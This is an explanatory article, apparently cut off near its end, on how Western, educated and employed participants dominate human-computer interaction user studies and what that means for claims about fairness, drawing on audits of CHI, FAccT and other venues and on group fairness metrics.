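# Western, educated and employed participants in human-computer interaction studies, and the limits they set on claims about fairness

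## What WEIRD samples are and what a fairness claim asserts

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Much of its evidence comes from user studies, in which people use, judge or discuss a system and their behaviour or answers are the data. Many of these systems rely on machine learning (ML), which means developers train them on data instead of writing out every rule. For example, when someone asks a kitchen voice assistant for a ten-minute timer, software trained on recorded speech turns the sound into words, and the device sets the timer or gets it wrong. To test the assistant, a team might bring thirty people into a laboratory, have each speak ten commands, count the failures, and then ask the participants how much they trust it.

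The team wants to learn about everyone who might buy the assistant, not only those thirty people, and this larger group is the target population. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, distinguishes it from the source population, which the sample is drawn from, and gives the example of a team that wanted to study people in general but recruited first-year psychology students. A closely related term, the sampling frame, means the people who could have been in the study, such as everyone on a university mailing list. If the team takes whoever replies first, it has a convenience sample. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people and settings outside the study.

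A narrow sampling frame is sometimes appropriate. Research on how restorative justice affects victims of violent crime should recruit victims of violent crime, as Bulbulia points out, and a vaccine trial in one population may be as informative as a trial in all of them. A sampling frame becomes a problem when it differs from the target population in a way that changes the result.

### The origin of the label

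Psychologists debated narrow sampling before HCI researchers did. Jeffrey Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008) examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association and found that their authors, participants and editors were predominantly American, although Americans make up less than 5% of the world's population. Two years later, *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) used Arnett's counts and introduced the term WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Between 2003 and 2007, 68% of the participants in the six journals came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

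The imbalance has shrunk only a little. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) returned to the same journals ten years later in *The neglected 95% revisited*. The American share had fallen to a little over 60%, but most of the difference went to other English-speaking and Western European countries. The majority world, roughly everywhere outside the wealthy West, supplied 4–5% of samples. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, checked 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together provided 8.7%.

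A narrow sample does not by itself make findings wrong. According to Henrich and colleagues, such a sample would be a reasonable guide to humans in general if researchers had good evidence that people vary little in what is being studied, or if the sample fell near the middle of the human range. To see whether either condition held, they gathered comparative experiments and arranged them in four steps: industrialised societies against small-scale ones, Western societies against other industrialised ones, Americans against other Westerners, and university-educated Americans or students against other Americans.

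At each step they found traits on which the usual participants stood at or near one end of the range. They therefore called these participants outliers, which is a stronger claim than saying that they differ from other people. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. Across the 16 societies tested, American undergraduates were the most susceptible. One line had to be about a fifth longer than the other before they judged the two equal. The San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion.

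### Experiments on fairness and cooperation

Fairness was one of the main areas that showed the same pattern. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of real money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Players in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, researchers were treating this as evidence of an evolved, universal motive.

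Field teams then took the game and others like it to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. The teams also ran the Dictator Game, in which the second player cannot refuse. In that game, American adults made the highest average offer of 15 societies, nearly double that of the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Offers rose with a society's involvement in markets and with participation in a world religion. Henrich and colleagues therefore suggest that the games had been measuring a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers, which developed alongside large societies.

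The Public Goods Game tests cooperation. Players put money into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies it by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. In one version, players can also pay to take money away from each other. Students in Zurich used this option against free-riders, and cooperation rose. When researchers repeated the experiment with students in various industrialised countries, many players in about half of the samples paid to punish people who had contributed *more* than they had, and the benefit to cooperation disappeared.

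These results do not divide neatly between WEIRD and non-WEIRD populations. The Chinese students in the Public Goods Game behaved much like the Western ones. Willingness to punish free-riders did not differ between populations once the analysis controlled for age, sex and other social characteristics. Students are also a poor guide to the rest of their own country. In the Dictator Game, adults in Missouri offered 47% on average, while first-year undergraduates offered 32%. Moral reasoning also differs by education. College-educated Americans argue almost entirely from individual rights and harm, while Americans without a degree also appeal to duties to the community and to ideas of the sacred.

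Researchers disagree about what the games measure. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that recruitment is badly unbalanced but suspect that players in different places interpret the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology. If they are right, a result from Zurich still doesn't carry over to other places. The same problem applies to any questionnaire about fairness, since two groups can give different answers because they understood the questions differently.

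### Objections to the label

Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world's population does not divide into WEIRD and non-WEIRD people and that the second term hides the differences among the people it covers. The researchers who coined the label largely agree. Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD*, write that they never intended a dichotomy and had devoted whole sections of the original article to variation within the West and within the United States. Henrich (2024), in *WEIRD*, an encyclopedia entry, compares the mistake to discovering penguins and calling the rest of nature "non-penguins". The criticism therefore applies mainly to how later researchers used the term.

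That use is flawed in practice because the label usually applies to a country rather than a person. A software engineer in Nairobi and a herder in northern Kenya both count as non-WEIRD, while a professor in Boston and a neighbour who left school at sixteen both count as WEIRD. For a study of a banking app, the engineer and the professor may well have more in common with each other than with the herder or the neighbour. *Generalizability is not optional*, a cross-cultural study of social discounting, argues that recruiting highly educated students in non-WEIRD societies, or people who take studies online, raises much the same problems as recruiting American undergraduates. Migration complicates the label further, since a participant at a Toronto laboratory may have grown up anywhere.

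Some researchers have tried to turn the acronym into a measurement by scoring each country on each letter. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments at many sites, did this and found that its "WEIRDness" score made no significant difference to how often an effect replicated. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* objects that the project tested an idiosyncratic selection of effects and had no theory connecting the score to them. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* adds that nobody has justified splitting the acronym into parts, since it was only ever a rhetorical device. Both objections are sound, but findings were still fairly consistent from site to site for the tasks the project chose. A WEIRD sample is therefore a reason to check whether a finding holds in other populations, but it doesn't prove that the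 finding won't.

HCI researchers adopted the term along with its faults. In *How WEIRD is HCI?*, Sturm, Oh and colleagues (2015) announced a workshop at CHI, the field's leading conference, to list design principles that were unlikely to hold in other countries. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined five years of the conference's papers and found that 73% of study findings rested on Western samples. They concede that the framework oversimplifies and ignores class, race and other differences within a country. They score "industrialised" by gross domestic product per head and "rich" by gross national income per head, which are nearly the same number for most countries.

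None of the five letters in WEIRD stands for employment. Researchers cannot infer from national income whether a given participant has a job, since every WEIRD country has people who are unemployed, retired, too ill to work or at home caring for relatives. A Western, educated sample can include or exclude these people, and researchers can find out which only by asking the participants.

### Three claims about fairness

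Suppose the team with the voice assistant reports that its product is fair. The team could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The team may be claiming that the assistant performs equally well for different groups. The evidence is a count of errors for each group, such as older and younger speakers or speakers with different accents. A gap between groups is a performance disparity. Measuring it doesn't require anyone's opinion, but the team needs speech from every group it mentions, because a group that is missing from the test has no error rate.

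The claim may instead be about perceived fairness, meaning that people regard the assistant, or a rule for making decisions, as fair. The only evidence for such a claim is participants' answers. Asking more people from the same mailing list will make the estimate more precise, but it will still only estimate what people on that list think.

A fairness claim may also concern a design feature. A bank might show rejected applicants an explanation of the decision and report that this helps users judge whether the decision was fair, or get a wrong one reversed. This is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it requires comparing people who saw the explanation with people who did not. If the bank says that the explanation helps *all* users, it also needs to know that the benefit does not depend on, for instance, how long someone went to school. Linxen and colleagues cite earlier research in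 which culture affected people's trust in certain website designs and country of origin affected whether they took up smartwatches. Those findings concern trust and adoption, so they give only indirect reason to doubt that features meant to support fairness help all users.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. A lender can have the same error rate for every group and still seem unfair to its applicants. An explanation can make applicants more satisfied without changing any decisions, and if the decisions were biased, the explanation makes the bias harder to notice.

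### Four ways to define equal treatment

For systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, researchers often express fairness as a group fairness metric, a formula by which a system counts as fair when some count or rate is equal across groups. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) define four such metrics. In the notation below, S is the person's group (A or B), y = 1 means the person is qualified, y = 0 means the person is not, and ŷ = 1 means the system selects the person. N is a number of people, and P( … | … ) is the proportion selected among the people described after the bar.

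- Quantitative parity requires equal numbers of people selected: N(ŷ = 1, S = A) = N(ŷ = 1, S = B).
- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | S = B).
- Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the qualified, known as true positive rates: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = B).
- Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and, in addition, equal selection rates among the unqualified, known as false positive rates: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, S = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, S = B).

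(The text of Sasaki and colleagues calls the last of these rates the false negative rate in one place, but their formula compares false positives.)

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 50 from group B, 10 of them qualified. The employer's system selects 30 people from group A, all of them qualified, and 15 from group B, 6 of them qualified.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
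|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 30 people | 15 people | No |
| Demographic parity | 30 of 100 = 30% | 15 of 50 = 30% | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | 30 of 50 = 60% | 6 of 10 = 60% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | 60% of qualified, 0 of 50 = 0% of unqualified | 60% of qualified, 9 of 40 = 22.5% of unqualified | No |

The employer can truthfully report that the system meets two standard definitions of fairness, even though unqualified applicants had a better than one-in-five chance of selection in group B and no chance in group A.

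A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. Suppose that the system satisfies equalised odds, so that in both groups it selects the same share *t* of qualified applicants and the same share *f* of unqualified ones. Half of group A is qualified, so its overall selection rate is 0.5*t* + 0.5*f*. A fifth of group B is qualified, so its rate is 0.2*t* + 0.8*f*. These rates are equal, as demographic parity requires, only when *t* = *f*, which means that a qualified applicant has no better chance than an unqualified one. If quantitative parity is also required, the employer must reject everyone, because equal selection rates in groups of 100 and 50 give equal numbers of people only when both rates are zero.

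The metrics also differ in what an employer must know to apply them. Anyone with a list of applicants and a list of offers can check quantitative and demographic parity. Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on who was qualified. In the hiring scenario that Sasaki and colleagues use, "qualified" means achieving high sales after a year in the job, which an employer can't observe for the people it turned away. A fairness claim based on these two metrics is about performance, because they compare how often the system is right or wrong in each group, while the parity metrics compare outcomes whether or not the decisions were correct.

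No calculation can show which of the four definitions an employer ought to satisfy. One approach is to ask people which definition they find appropriate, which makes it a question of perceived fairness. Sasaki and colleagues asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States, and the most popular answer was not the same in every country.

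## Where participants come from, by conference and country

The survey by Sasaki and colleagues covered four countries, but most studies of perceived fairness recruit in only one, most often the United States. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers read a conference's published papers, note who took part in each study and where they lived, and compare the totals with the world's population. Linxen and colleagues did this for CHI, and most later auditors copied their method.

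### How an audit counts participants

Linxen and colleagues started with all 3,269 papers that CHI published from 2016 to 2020. One of them read every paper and removed 501 that reported no study of human participants, which left 2,768. A second author coded 139 of the papers separately, and the two agreed almost perfectly. All the audit's geographical results come from the 1,076 papers, or 39% of those with participants, that named a country or gave enough detail to infer one. For example, if a paper mentioned recruitment at a local university and all its authors worked in Canada, the team counted the participants as living in Canada.

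Leaving out papers that don't name a country probably makes CHI look more international than it is. Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama (2023), in *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, audited studies of how people deal with passwords, phishing and privacy settings. They point out that recruiting outside the West is uncommon, so researchers who do it would probably mention it. If so, papers that don't name a country are more likely than the others to have Western participants.

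One paper can cover several countries, so Linxen and colleagues counted samples, each consisting of the participants from one country in one paper. For example, a paper covering 20 people in Canada and 300 in India adds two samples and 320 participants to the totals. The 1,076 papers contained 1,507 samples, of which 1,102 (73%) came from Western countries. "Western" here means the countries that the political scientist Samuel Huntington assigned to Western civilisation, plus all members of the European Union.

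Of the other 405 samples, 85 came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which are above the median for schooling, income and democracy. The remaining 320, or 21% of all samples, came from the rest of the non-Western world. Over the five years, 102 of the world's 195 countries had no samples.

### The representation ratio and the rank correlations

A large country should supply more participants than a small one, so raw counts do not show which countries researchers overstudy. Linxen and colleagues therefore calculated a representation ratio, ψ, for each country:

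ψ = (country's share of participants or samples) ÷ (country's share of world population)

The ratio is a country's share of participants divided by its share of the world's population. A ratio of 1 means that the country supplies participants in proportion to its population, and a ratio of 2 means that it supplies twice as many. People in the United States made up 54.84% of the participants whose country was known, and the United States has about 4.25% of the world's population, so its ratio is 54.84 ÷ 4.25, or about 12.9.

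The ratio can also be calculated from samples. China and India were the fifth and sixth most studied countries, with 64 and 57 samples, but their ratios were only 0.23 and 0.21, meaning each had less than a quarter of the samples expected for its population. Great Britain had 169 samples and a ratio of 12.9. The ratio means little for very small countries. St Lucia ranked first, with a ratio of 28, because of one sample.

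To test whether the overstudied countries are also the more educated, richer and more democratic ones, the team used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on ranks. It works by comparing countries in pairs. Finland has more years of schooling per person than India and also a higher ψ, so this pair is concordant. A pair in which the country with more schooling has the lower ψ is discordant. Leaving ties aside, tau is

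τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (all pairs)

Tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.46 for average years of schooling and 0.50 for gross domestic product per head, national income per head and political rights. A tau of 0.50 means that about three in four pairs of countries rank in the same order on both variables being compared. The calculation covers only the 90 or so countries with at least one sample, and it describes those countries, not the participants' own schooling or income.

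### Shares of papers, samples and participants

Linxen and colleagues report that 45.82% of CHI's samples came from the United States, but they mistakenly divided the 493 American samples by the number of papers, 1,076. Dividing by the total number of samples, 1,507, gives 32.7%. Other numbers in the same article support the lower figure. The article gives the United States a sample ratio of 7.70, which is 32.7 ÷ 4.25, whereas 45.82 ÷ 4.25 would be 10.8. The American share was also between 24.84% and 43.56% in each of the five years, so it cannot be 45.82% overall. The 45.82% is the share of papers with a known country that included participants in the United States.

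The mistake changes how CHI compares with other fields. Hasegawa and colleagues found that 329 of 791 samples in usable privacy and security research, or 41.6%, were American. That share is lower than CHI's if the CHI figure is taken as 45.8%, but clearly higher if it is 32.7%.

The Western share depends on whether researchers count samples, participants or papers. Western countries supplied 73.1% of CHI's samples. Hasegawa and colleagues counted individual participants in the same data and got 69.9%. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, counted papers and found that 75.9% had exclusively Western participants. These three figures are close, but a single large study can make a country's share of participants very different from its share of samples. Japan provided only 6 of the 791 samples in usable privacy and security but nearly 10% of the participants, because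 one Japanese study recruited 20,645 people.

### Four other fields

*WEIRD FAccTs* audits FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Three of its authors, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), later audited the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) in *WEIRD ICWSM*. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, audited 17 years of the leading conference for research on how people respond to robots. The table lists these audits alongside audits of CHI and of usable privacy and security, and groups those that counted similar things.

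| Field or conference | Audit | Period | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | Linxen and colleagues | 2016–2020 | 1,507 samples | 73.1% Western |
| Usable privacy and security (ten venues) | Hasegawa and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 791 samples | 78.9% Western |
| Human-robot interaction | Seaborn and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 272 study locations | 74.6% Western |
| CHI, recounted | Septiandri and colleagues | 2016–2020 | 1,076 papers | 75.9% exclusively Western |
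| FAccT | Septiandri and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 128 papers | 84.4% exclusively Western |
| ICWSM | Septiandri and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 420 papers | 37.4% exclusively Western |

The first three rows agree fairly well, although all of them are affected by missing information. Hasegawa and colleagues could not identify a country for 32% of their papers. In human-robot interaction, only 259 of 827 studies gave a location. Seaborn and colleagues also recorded nationality, since a university laboratory may recruit students from many other countries. Only 74 studies reported it. Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality the team could count, 79% were Western. This is consistent with the location data, but too few studies report nationality to be sure that the two measures agree.

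The FAccT and ICWSM figures need more care, because much of the research behind them did not recruit anyone.

### Why the FAccT figure is mainly about datasets

Of the 128 FAccT papers, 90 used only existing datasets, 35 used only data their authors had collected, for instance through interviews or surveys, and 3 used both. The three most popular datasets describe people who did not try out a system or tell a researcher whether it seemed fair. Adult Income, which comes from an American national survey, appeared in 23 papers. COMPAS, a set of records about reoffending in the United States, appeared in 21, and a German dataset on credit appeared in 13.

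The 84% figure therefore mostly reflects whose records researchers use to test algorithms. This matters for claims about performance disparities, since an error rate calculated on American records may not hold for people in Indonesia. The figure is weak evidence of whose opinions of fairness researchers have collected. The data authors collected themselves were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant.

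Reusing datasets also inflates the number of participants. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, to show how much the field relies on a few sources, so the 1,000 people in the German credit data became 13,000. By this count, 93.6% of FAccT's participants were American, although only 63% of papers used exclusively American data.

FAccT's participants are more Western than CHI's, but its correlations with schooling, income and democracy are weaker (0.31 to 0.36, against 0.46 to 0.50). Septiandri and colleagues explain that this can happen because tau uses only the order of the countries, so extreme concentration in one rich country hardly affects it. If half of the American participants were removed, the United States would still rank first and tau would stay the same.

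The order of the many countries with one or two papers has far more influence on the correlation with income. Guyana appeared in only one FAccT paper, but its population is so small that its ratio is 43, compared with 11 for the United States, which appeared in 106 papers. Since Guyana is the poorer country, this pair counts against a correlation with income. It is unclear why FAccT scores lower than CHI. The team tested four possible explanations (the set of countries, the number of papers, the reuse of datasets and the authors' locations) and found no evidence for any of them.

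The scores also depend on which statistic is used for each letter of WEIRD. In the ICWSM audit, Septiandri and colleagues measured industrialisation with an index of manufacturing performance instead of gross domestic product per head. FAccT's correlation for "industrialised" fell from 0.35 to 0.01, and CHI's fell from 0.50 to 0.27.

ICWSM looks much less Western than the other conferences, partly because of how the auditors handled missing information. Most of its papers analyse social media data, and 181 of the 420 did not report where the users lived. For these, the auditors assumed that the users were spread across countries in the same proportions as the platform's users as a whole. Twitter users of unknown location are therefore counted as a mixture of Western and non-Western people, even if all the users in a particular paper lived in the United States.

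When the auditors left out the 181 papers, the remaining 239 were more Western. The audit found 157 exclusively Western papers in total, so they could make up as much as 66% of the 239. The audit also compares the 27% of ICWSM papers that use only American data with 93.6% for FAccT and 54.8% for CHI. The FAccT and CHI figures are shares of participants rather than papers, so the FAccT figure comparable to ICWSM's 27% is 63% of papers.

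### Studies of perceived fairness

CHI papers cover topics from keyboards to pregnancy apps, so a figure for the whole conference may not hold for research on fairness. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) reviewed that research in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*. They searched the CHI and FAccT proceedings for papers that contained a word such as "fairness", "equity" or "trust" together with "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". They read the 1,260 results and kept 200 that had studied people's perceptions, 166 from CHI and 34 from FAccT. Because "trust" was one of the search terms, some of these papers are more about trust in algorithms than about fairness.

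The team counted each of the 283 studies in the 200 papers separately. The audit is better evidence about perceived fairness than the FAccT figure of 84% because it leaves out mathematical papers that did not study users.

The team could not work out where the participants were for 102 of the 283 studies (36%). Of the 180 studies with a known location, 97 (54%) had participants only in the United States. (The article's results section gives 95 and its discussion gives 97.) Germany followed with 11 and the United Kingdom with 9. Another 30 studies recruited in several countries, which leaves about 35 for all other countries combined. Only two studies had participants from South America, and none had participants from Africa.

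The American-only share of all 283 studies could be anywhere from 34%, if none of the studies with unknown locations took place solely in the United States, to about 70%, if all of them did. The true share may be closer to 70%. Van Berkel and colleagues cite an analysis by Kou and colleagues, who found that CHI authors were more likely to name the country in the title and text when their study took place outside the West. Studies that don't give a location are therefore more likely to have taken place in a Western country.

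van Berkel and colleagues describe their 54% as similar to the 54.8% that Linxen and colleagues reported for CHI. The match is a coincidence, since the first number is a share of studies and the second a share of individual participants. A closer comparison is the share of CHI papers that included *any* American participants, which was 45.8%. Studies of perceived fairness that recruited *only* Americans were more common than that. The periods differ, and a paper can contain more than one study, but the comparison suggests that research on perceived fairness is more American than CHI as a whole.

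Most of the studies were also small. The median number of participants was 34, and the mean was 183 because a minority of studies were very large. Small studies can still be good, depending on their purpose. In 120 of the 283, the researchers analysed their material qualitatively, for example by reading interview transcripts for recurring themes. Sixteen good interviews may be enough to discover a complaint that nobody had thought of, but not to estimate how many people share it.

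Nearly all the large studies used crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, including taking part in studies, through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. The median crowdworker study had 276 participants, compared with 25 for studies of the general public and 16 for studies of experts or people with a direct stake in the system. Crowdworkers took part in 86 of the studies, about 30%, but made up roughly 83% of all participants, calculated by multiplying the number of studies of each type by their average size.

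Many of the percentages this research reports depend on who works on crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. According to data that van Berkel and colleagues cite, about 75% of Mechanical Turk workers in August 2020 were in the United States and 16% in India. Hasegawa and colleagues note that Prolific's workers are mostly in the United Kingdom, followed by the United States and other European countries. Even a sample of a thousand people recruited this way might include no one from Africa or South America.

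Van Berkel and colleagues compare research on ride-hailing drivers for Ola, an Indian company, with research on drivers for Uber and Lyft in the United States. Drivers in both countries had little money to spare and distrusted how the software calculated their ratings. Many of the Indian drivers had never had a smartphone or used the internet before, and they combined the app with older ways of finding customers. American drivers objected to company control over work they had expected to be independent, and to features such as surge pricing. Different teams carried out these studies with different questions, so the contrast does not measure a national difference, but it does show that a list of fairness complaints from American drivers would have been incomplete for India.

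### Why participants live where researchers work

Researchers mostly recruit in the countries where they work. In 874 of the 1,076 CHI papers (81%), all the participants lived in a country where at least one author worked. In 108 papers (10%), none did. In usable privacy and security, 81% of studies likewise recruited only in the authors' countries. In the audit of perceived fairness, 75% of the studies with a known location recruited in the first author's country. Checking only the first author's country makes a match less likely, so the lower figure does not show that fairness researchers recruit abroad more often.

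These percentages are partly a product of the method. When a paper does not name the participants' country, auditors may infer it from the authors' institutions, which automatically makes the participants local. Hasegawa and colleagues inferred the country this way for 114 of the 485 papers they audited. The inference seems reasonable for a study on the authors' own campus, and even if those papers were removed, most of the others would still have local participants.

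Participants tend to come from the countries where authors work, so the location of authors explains much of the skew. All authors were at Western institutions in 87% of usable privacy and security papers and 83% of CHI papers. Language and travel also keep recruitment local. When all-Western teams in usable security recruited only in their own countries, 56% of their studies were interviews or laboratory sessions. When they included non-Western participants from other countries, only 33% were, and 60% were surveys, which people can complete online. Apart from Indian workers on Mechanical Turk, these teams typically reached non-Western participants by advertising on social media or through a colleague from the region, who recruited people through personal contacts.

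The evidence that international collaboration produces more varied samples is modest. At CHI, papers with authors from more countries tended to have participants from somewhat less educated, less rich and less democratic countries, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.23. Septiandri and colleagues found no significant relationship at FAccT, where only 32 papers had authors from more than one country. In studies of perceived fairness, 25% of international teams recruited in several countries, compared with 13% of teams from a single country. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

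Peer review may be a further obstacle. *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction* (Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports on four focus groups with 16 HCI researchers who had written or reviewed papers about the Global South. Participants described reviewers who treated such work as relevant only to international development, dismissed its theoretical contributions and expected authors to justify at length why knowledge from Global South communities mattered. Ten of the 16 had received reviews they considered biased.

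One way to qualify for the focus groups was to have received a biased review, so the results don't measure how common such reviews are or how many papers they keep from being published. Almost all the participants studied Africa, Asia or Latin America, but 13 of the 16 worked in North America, which illustrates how far Western institutions dominate the field.

### Has the skew shrunk?

The non-Western share of CHI's samples rose from 16.3% in 2016 to 30.2% in 2020, though not steadily. Linxen and colleagues call the rise encouraging.

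| Year | Non-Western samples | US samples | Other Western samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16.3% | 37.8% | 45.9% |
| 2017 | 28.7% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| 2018 | 23.3% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| 2019 | 30.1% | 28.0% | 41.9% |
| 2020 | 30.2% | 24.8% | 44.9% |

Nearly all of the increase happened between 2016 and 2017. The American share then dropped by almost 19 percentage points between 2018 and 2020, but about 12 of those points went to other Western countries and only 7 to the rest of the world. Thalmayer and colleagues found the same kind of shift in psychology. The conference's location may have contributed, since CHI met in North America from 2016 to 2018 and in Glasgow in 2019. Linxen and colleagues also cite a growing number of studies that cover several countries, many of which use online surveys or records of how people use a website. There were about 9 such papers a year up to 2018 and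 about 30 a year in 2019 and 2020.

Evidence from after 2020 gives no good reason to think the trend has continued. In usable privacy and security, the non-Western share of samples fell from 25.0% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2021, and the share of papers with at least one author at a non-Western institution stayed around 14%. Nigatu and colleagues rely on the audits of CHI, FAccT, ICWSM and usable security, rather than a new count of participants, for the claim that research concentrates on WEIRD countries. Their newest sources, Safir and colleagues (2025) and Sharma and Kumar (2025), support the separate claim that most authors work in WEIRD regions.

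Narrower reviews from 2026 show much the same imbalance. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), which covers robot research in virtual and augmented reality, found the field concentrated in Western countries, led by the United States and Germany, with the Global South almost absent. Nearly a third of the reports about participants it reviewed lacked basic details such as age, sex or origin. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track their emotions. Four of the studies came from South Asia, all from India.

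*Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) reviews a workshop on computing and ecological limits. Authorship has moved from the United States towards Europe, while the share from other regions remains small and has hardly grown in recent years. About 60% of the workshop's recent papers mention non-WEIRD countries or describe their subject as global, but the review did not establish how many of those papers involved people living in the countries they mention.

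## How recruitment selects educated and employed people

A country audit can show that a study's participants lived in the United States, but they may still have little in common with most Americans. Within every country, recruitment reaches some people far more easily than others. There is good evidence that it favours people who have been to university. Much less is known about employment, because the main reviews of HCI papers did not count it.

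### Who receives the invitation

Suppose a bank hires researchers to find out whether people think its automated loan decisions are fair. The researchers could advertise on a university campus, ask the bank's own staff, pay for access to an online panel or send the invitation to professional contacts. Most of the bank's customers will not hear about the study through any of these methods.

A campus mailing list reaches students and university employees. Everyone on a bank's staff list has a job, and many know more about credit than the bank's customers do. Van Berkel and colleagues reviewed 283 studies of perceived fairness. Of these, 31 recruited people who work on interactive or machine-learning systems. Another 83 recruited what the reviewers classed as the general public, but this category includes people found through university mailing lists. The review does not show how often companies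 test products on their own employees.

An online panel is a register of people who have signed up for studies, usually for money. It recruits from a wider population than a campus does, but even a large panel includes only a tiny share of a country's population. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Prolific has 101,954 active participants in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. The American figure is roughly one adult in 2,600.

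Joining Prolific takes some effort. The company uses an outside service to verify every participant's identity and runs more than 50 checks on the quality of their answers. One of its advertisements for Dutch participants, *Study participant*, lists as requirements a computer, a fast and reliable internet connection and the ability to concentrate on research tasks for up to an hour. This is a single advertisement copied by a job site, so it is weak evidence of what Prolific requires everywhere. But a person who goes online only by phone cannot take part in any study that needs a computer.

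Language requirements exclude more people. Prolific's participants speak over 80 languages, according to a presentation by two of its staff, Jones and Youens (2025), but researchers often accept only fluent English speakers. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a guide to testing whether people notice altered images, recommends this filter. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) also required fluent English for its American survey about fair hiring rules. The requirement makes sense when the questions are in English, but it excludes some immigrants who apply for jobs and loans in the same country.

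### Screening, time and pay

Researchers who use a panel often select people by their record in earlier studies. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports a Mechanical Turk survey about job-matching systems. Workers could take part only if they had completed at least 500 tasks and previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of when people find AI acceptable, the researchers also filtered Prolific members by approval rating and number of past surveys.

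Such filters exclude newcomers as well as careless respondents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* compared its 2,500 survey respondents with Prolific's active pool. The two groups differed only modestly on most demographic characteristics, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented among the respondents in all three countries.

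A high approval rating does not guarantee that a person is answering. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 8% of the Prolific respondents and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk respondents for using a language model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, possibly because they were working together. The samples are small, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. The high rate on Mechanical Turk casts doubt on what recent respondents there report about their schooling and jobs.

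Recruitment also favours people who are available when a study opens. A study on Prolific takes an average of two hours to collect all its data, according to Jones and Youens. Unless the researchers release places gradually, the sample will consist of people who were free and online during that time. A nurse on a day shift has little chance of taking part in a study that opens at ten in the morning.

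Panel studies generally pay modest rates. Fazlija and colleagues suggest a base rate of £9 an hour, and the job-matching survey paid $2.42 for an average of 18 minutes, or about $8 an hour. These sums probably appeal more to people who need the money than to people with high salaries, so pay may partly offset the tendency to recruit the well-off. This is hard to test across the research on perceived fairness because 38% of the studies van Berkel and colleagues reviewed did not report what participants received.

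### Two fairness studies from 2026

Recruitment outside the panels can also favor educated and employed people. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the fairness of cancer-detection models that were equally or unequally accurate for two racial groups. They recruited through the mailing lists of a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Participants who completed the survey entered a raffle for gift cards.

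Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers removed another 109 who took less than nine minutes, gave nearly the same rating throughout or answered two repeated questions too differently. This left 85 people. Checking the repeated questions can exclude people who are unsure what they think is fair, as well as people who are not paying attention.

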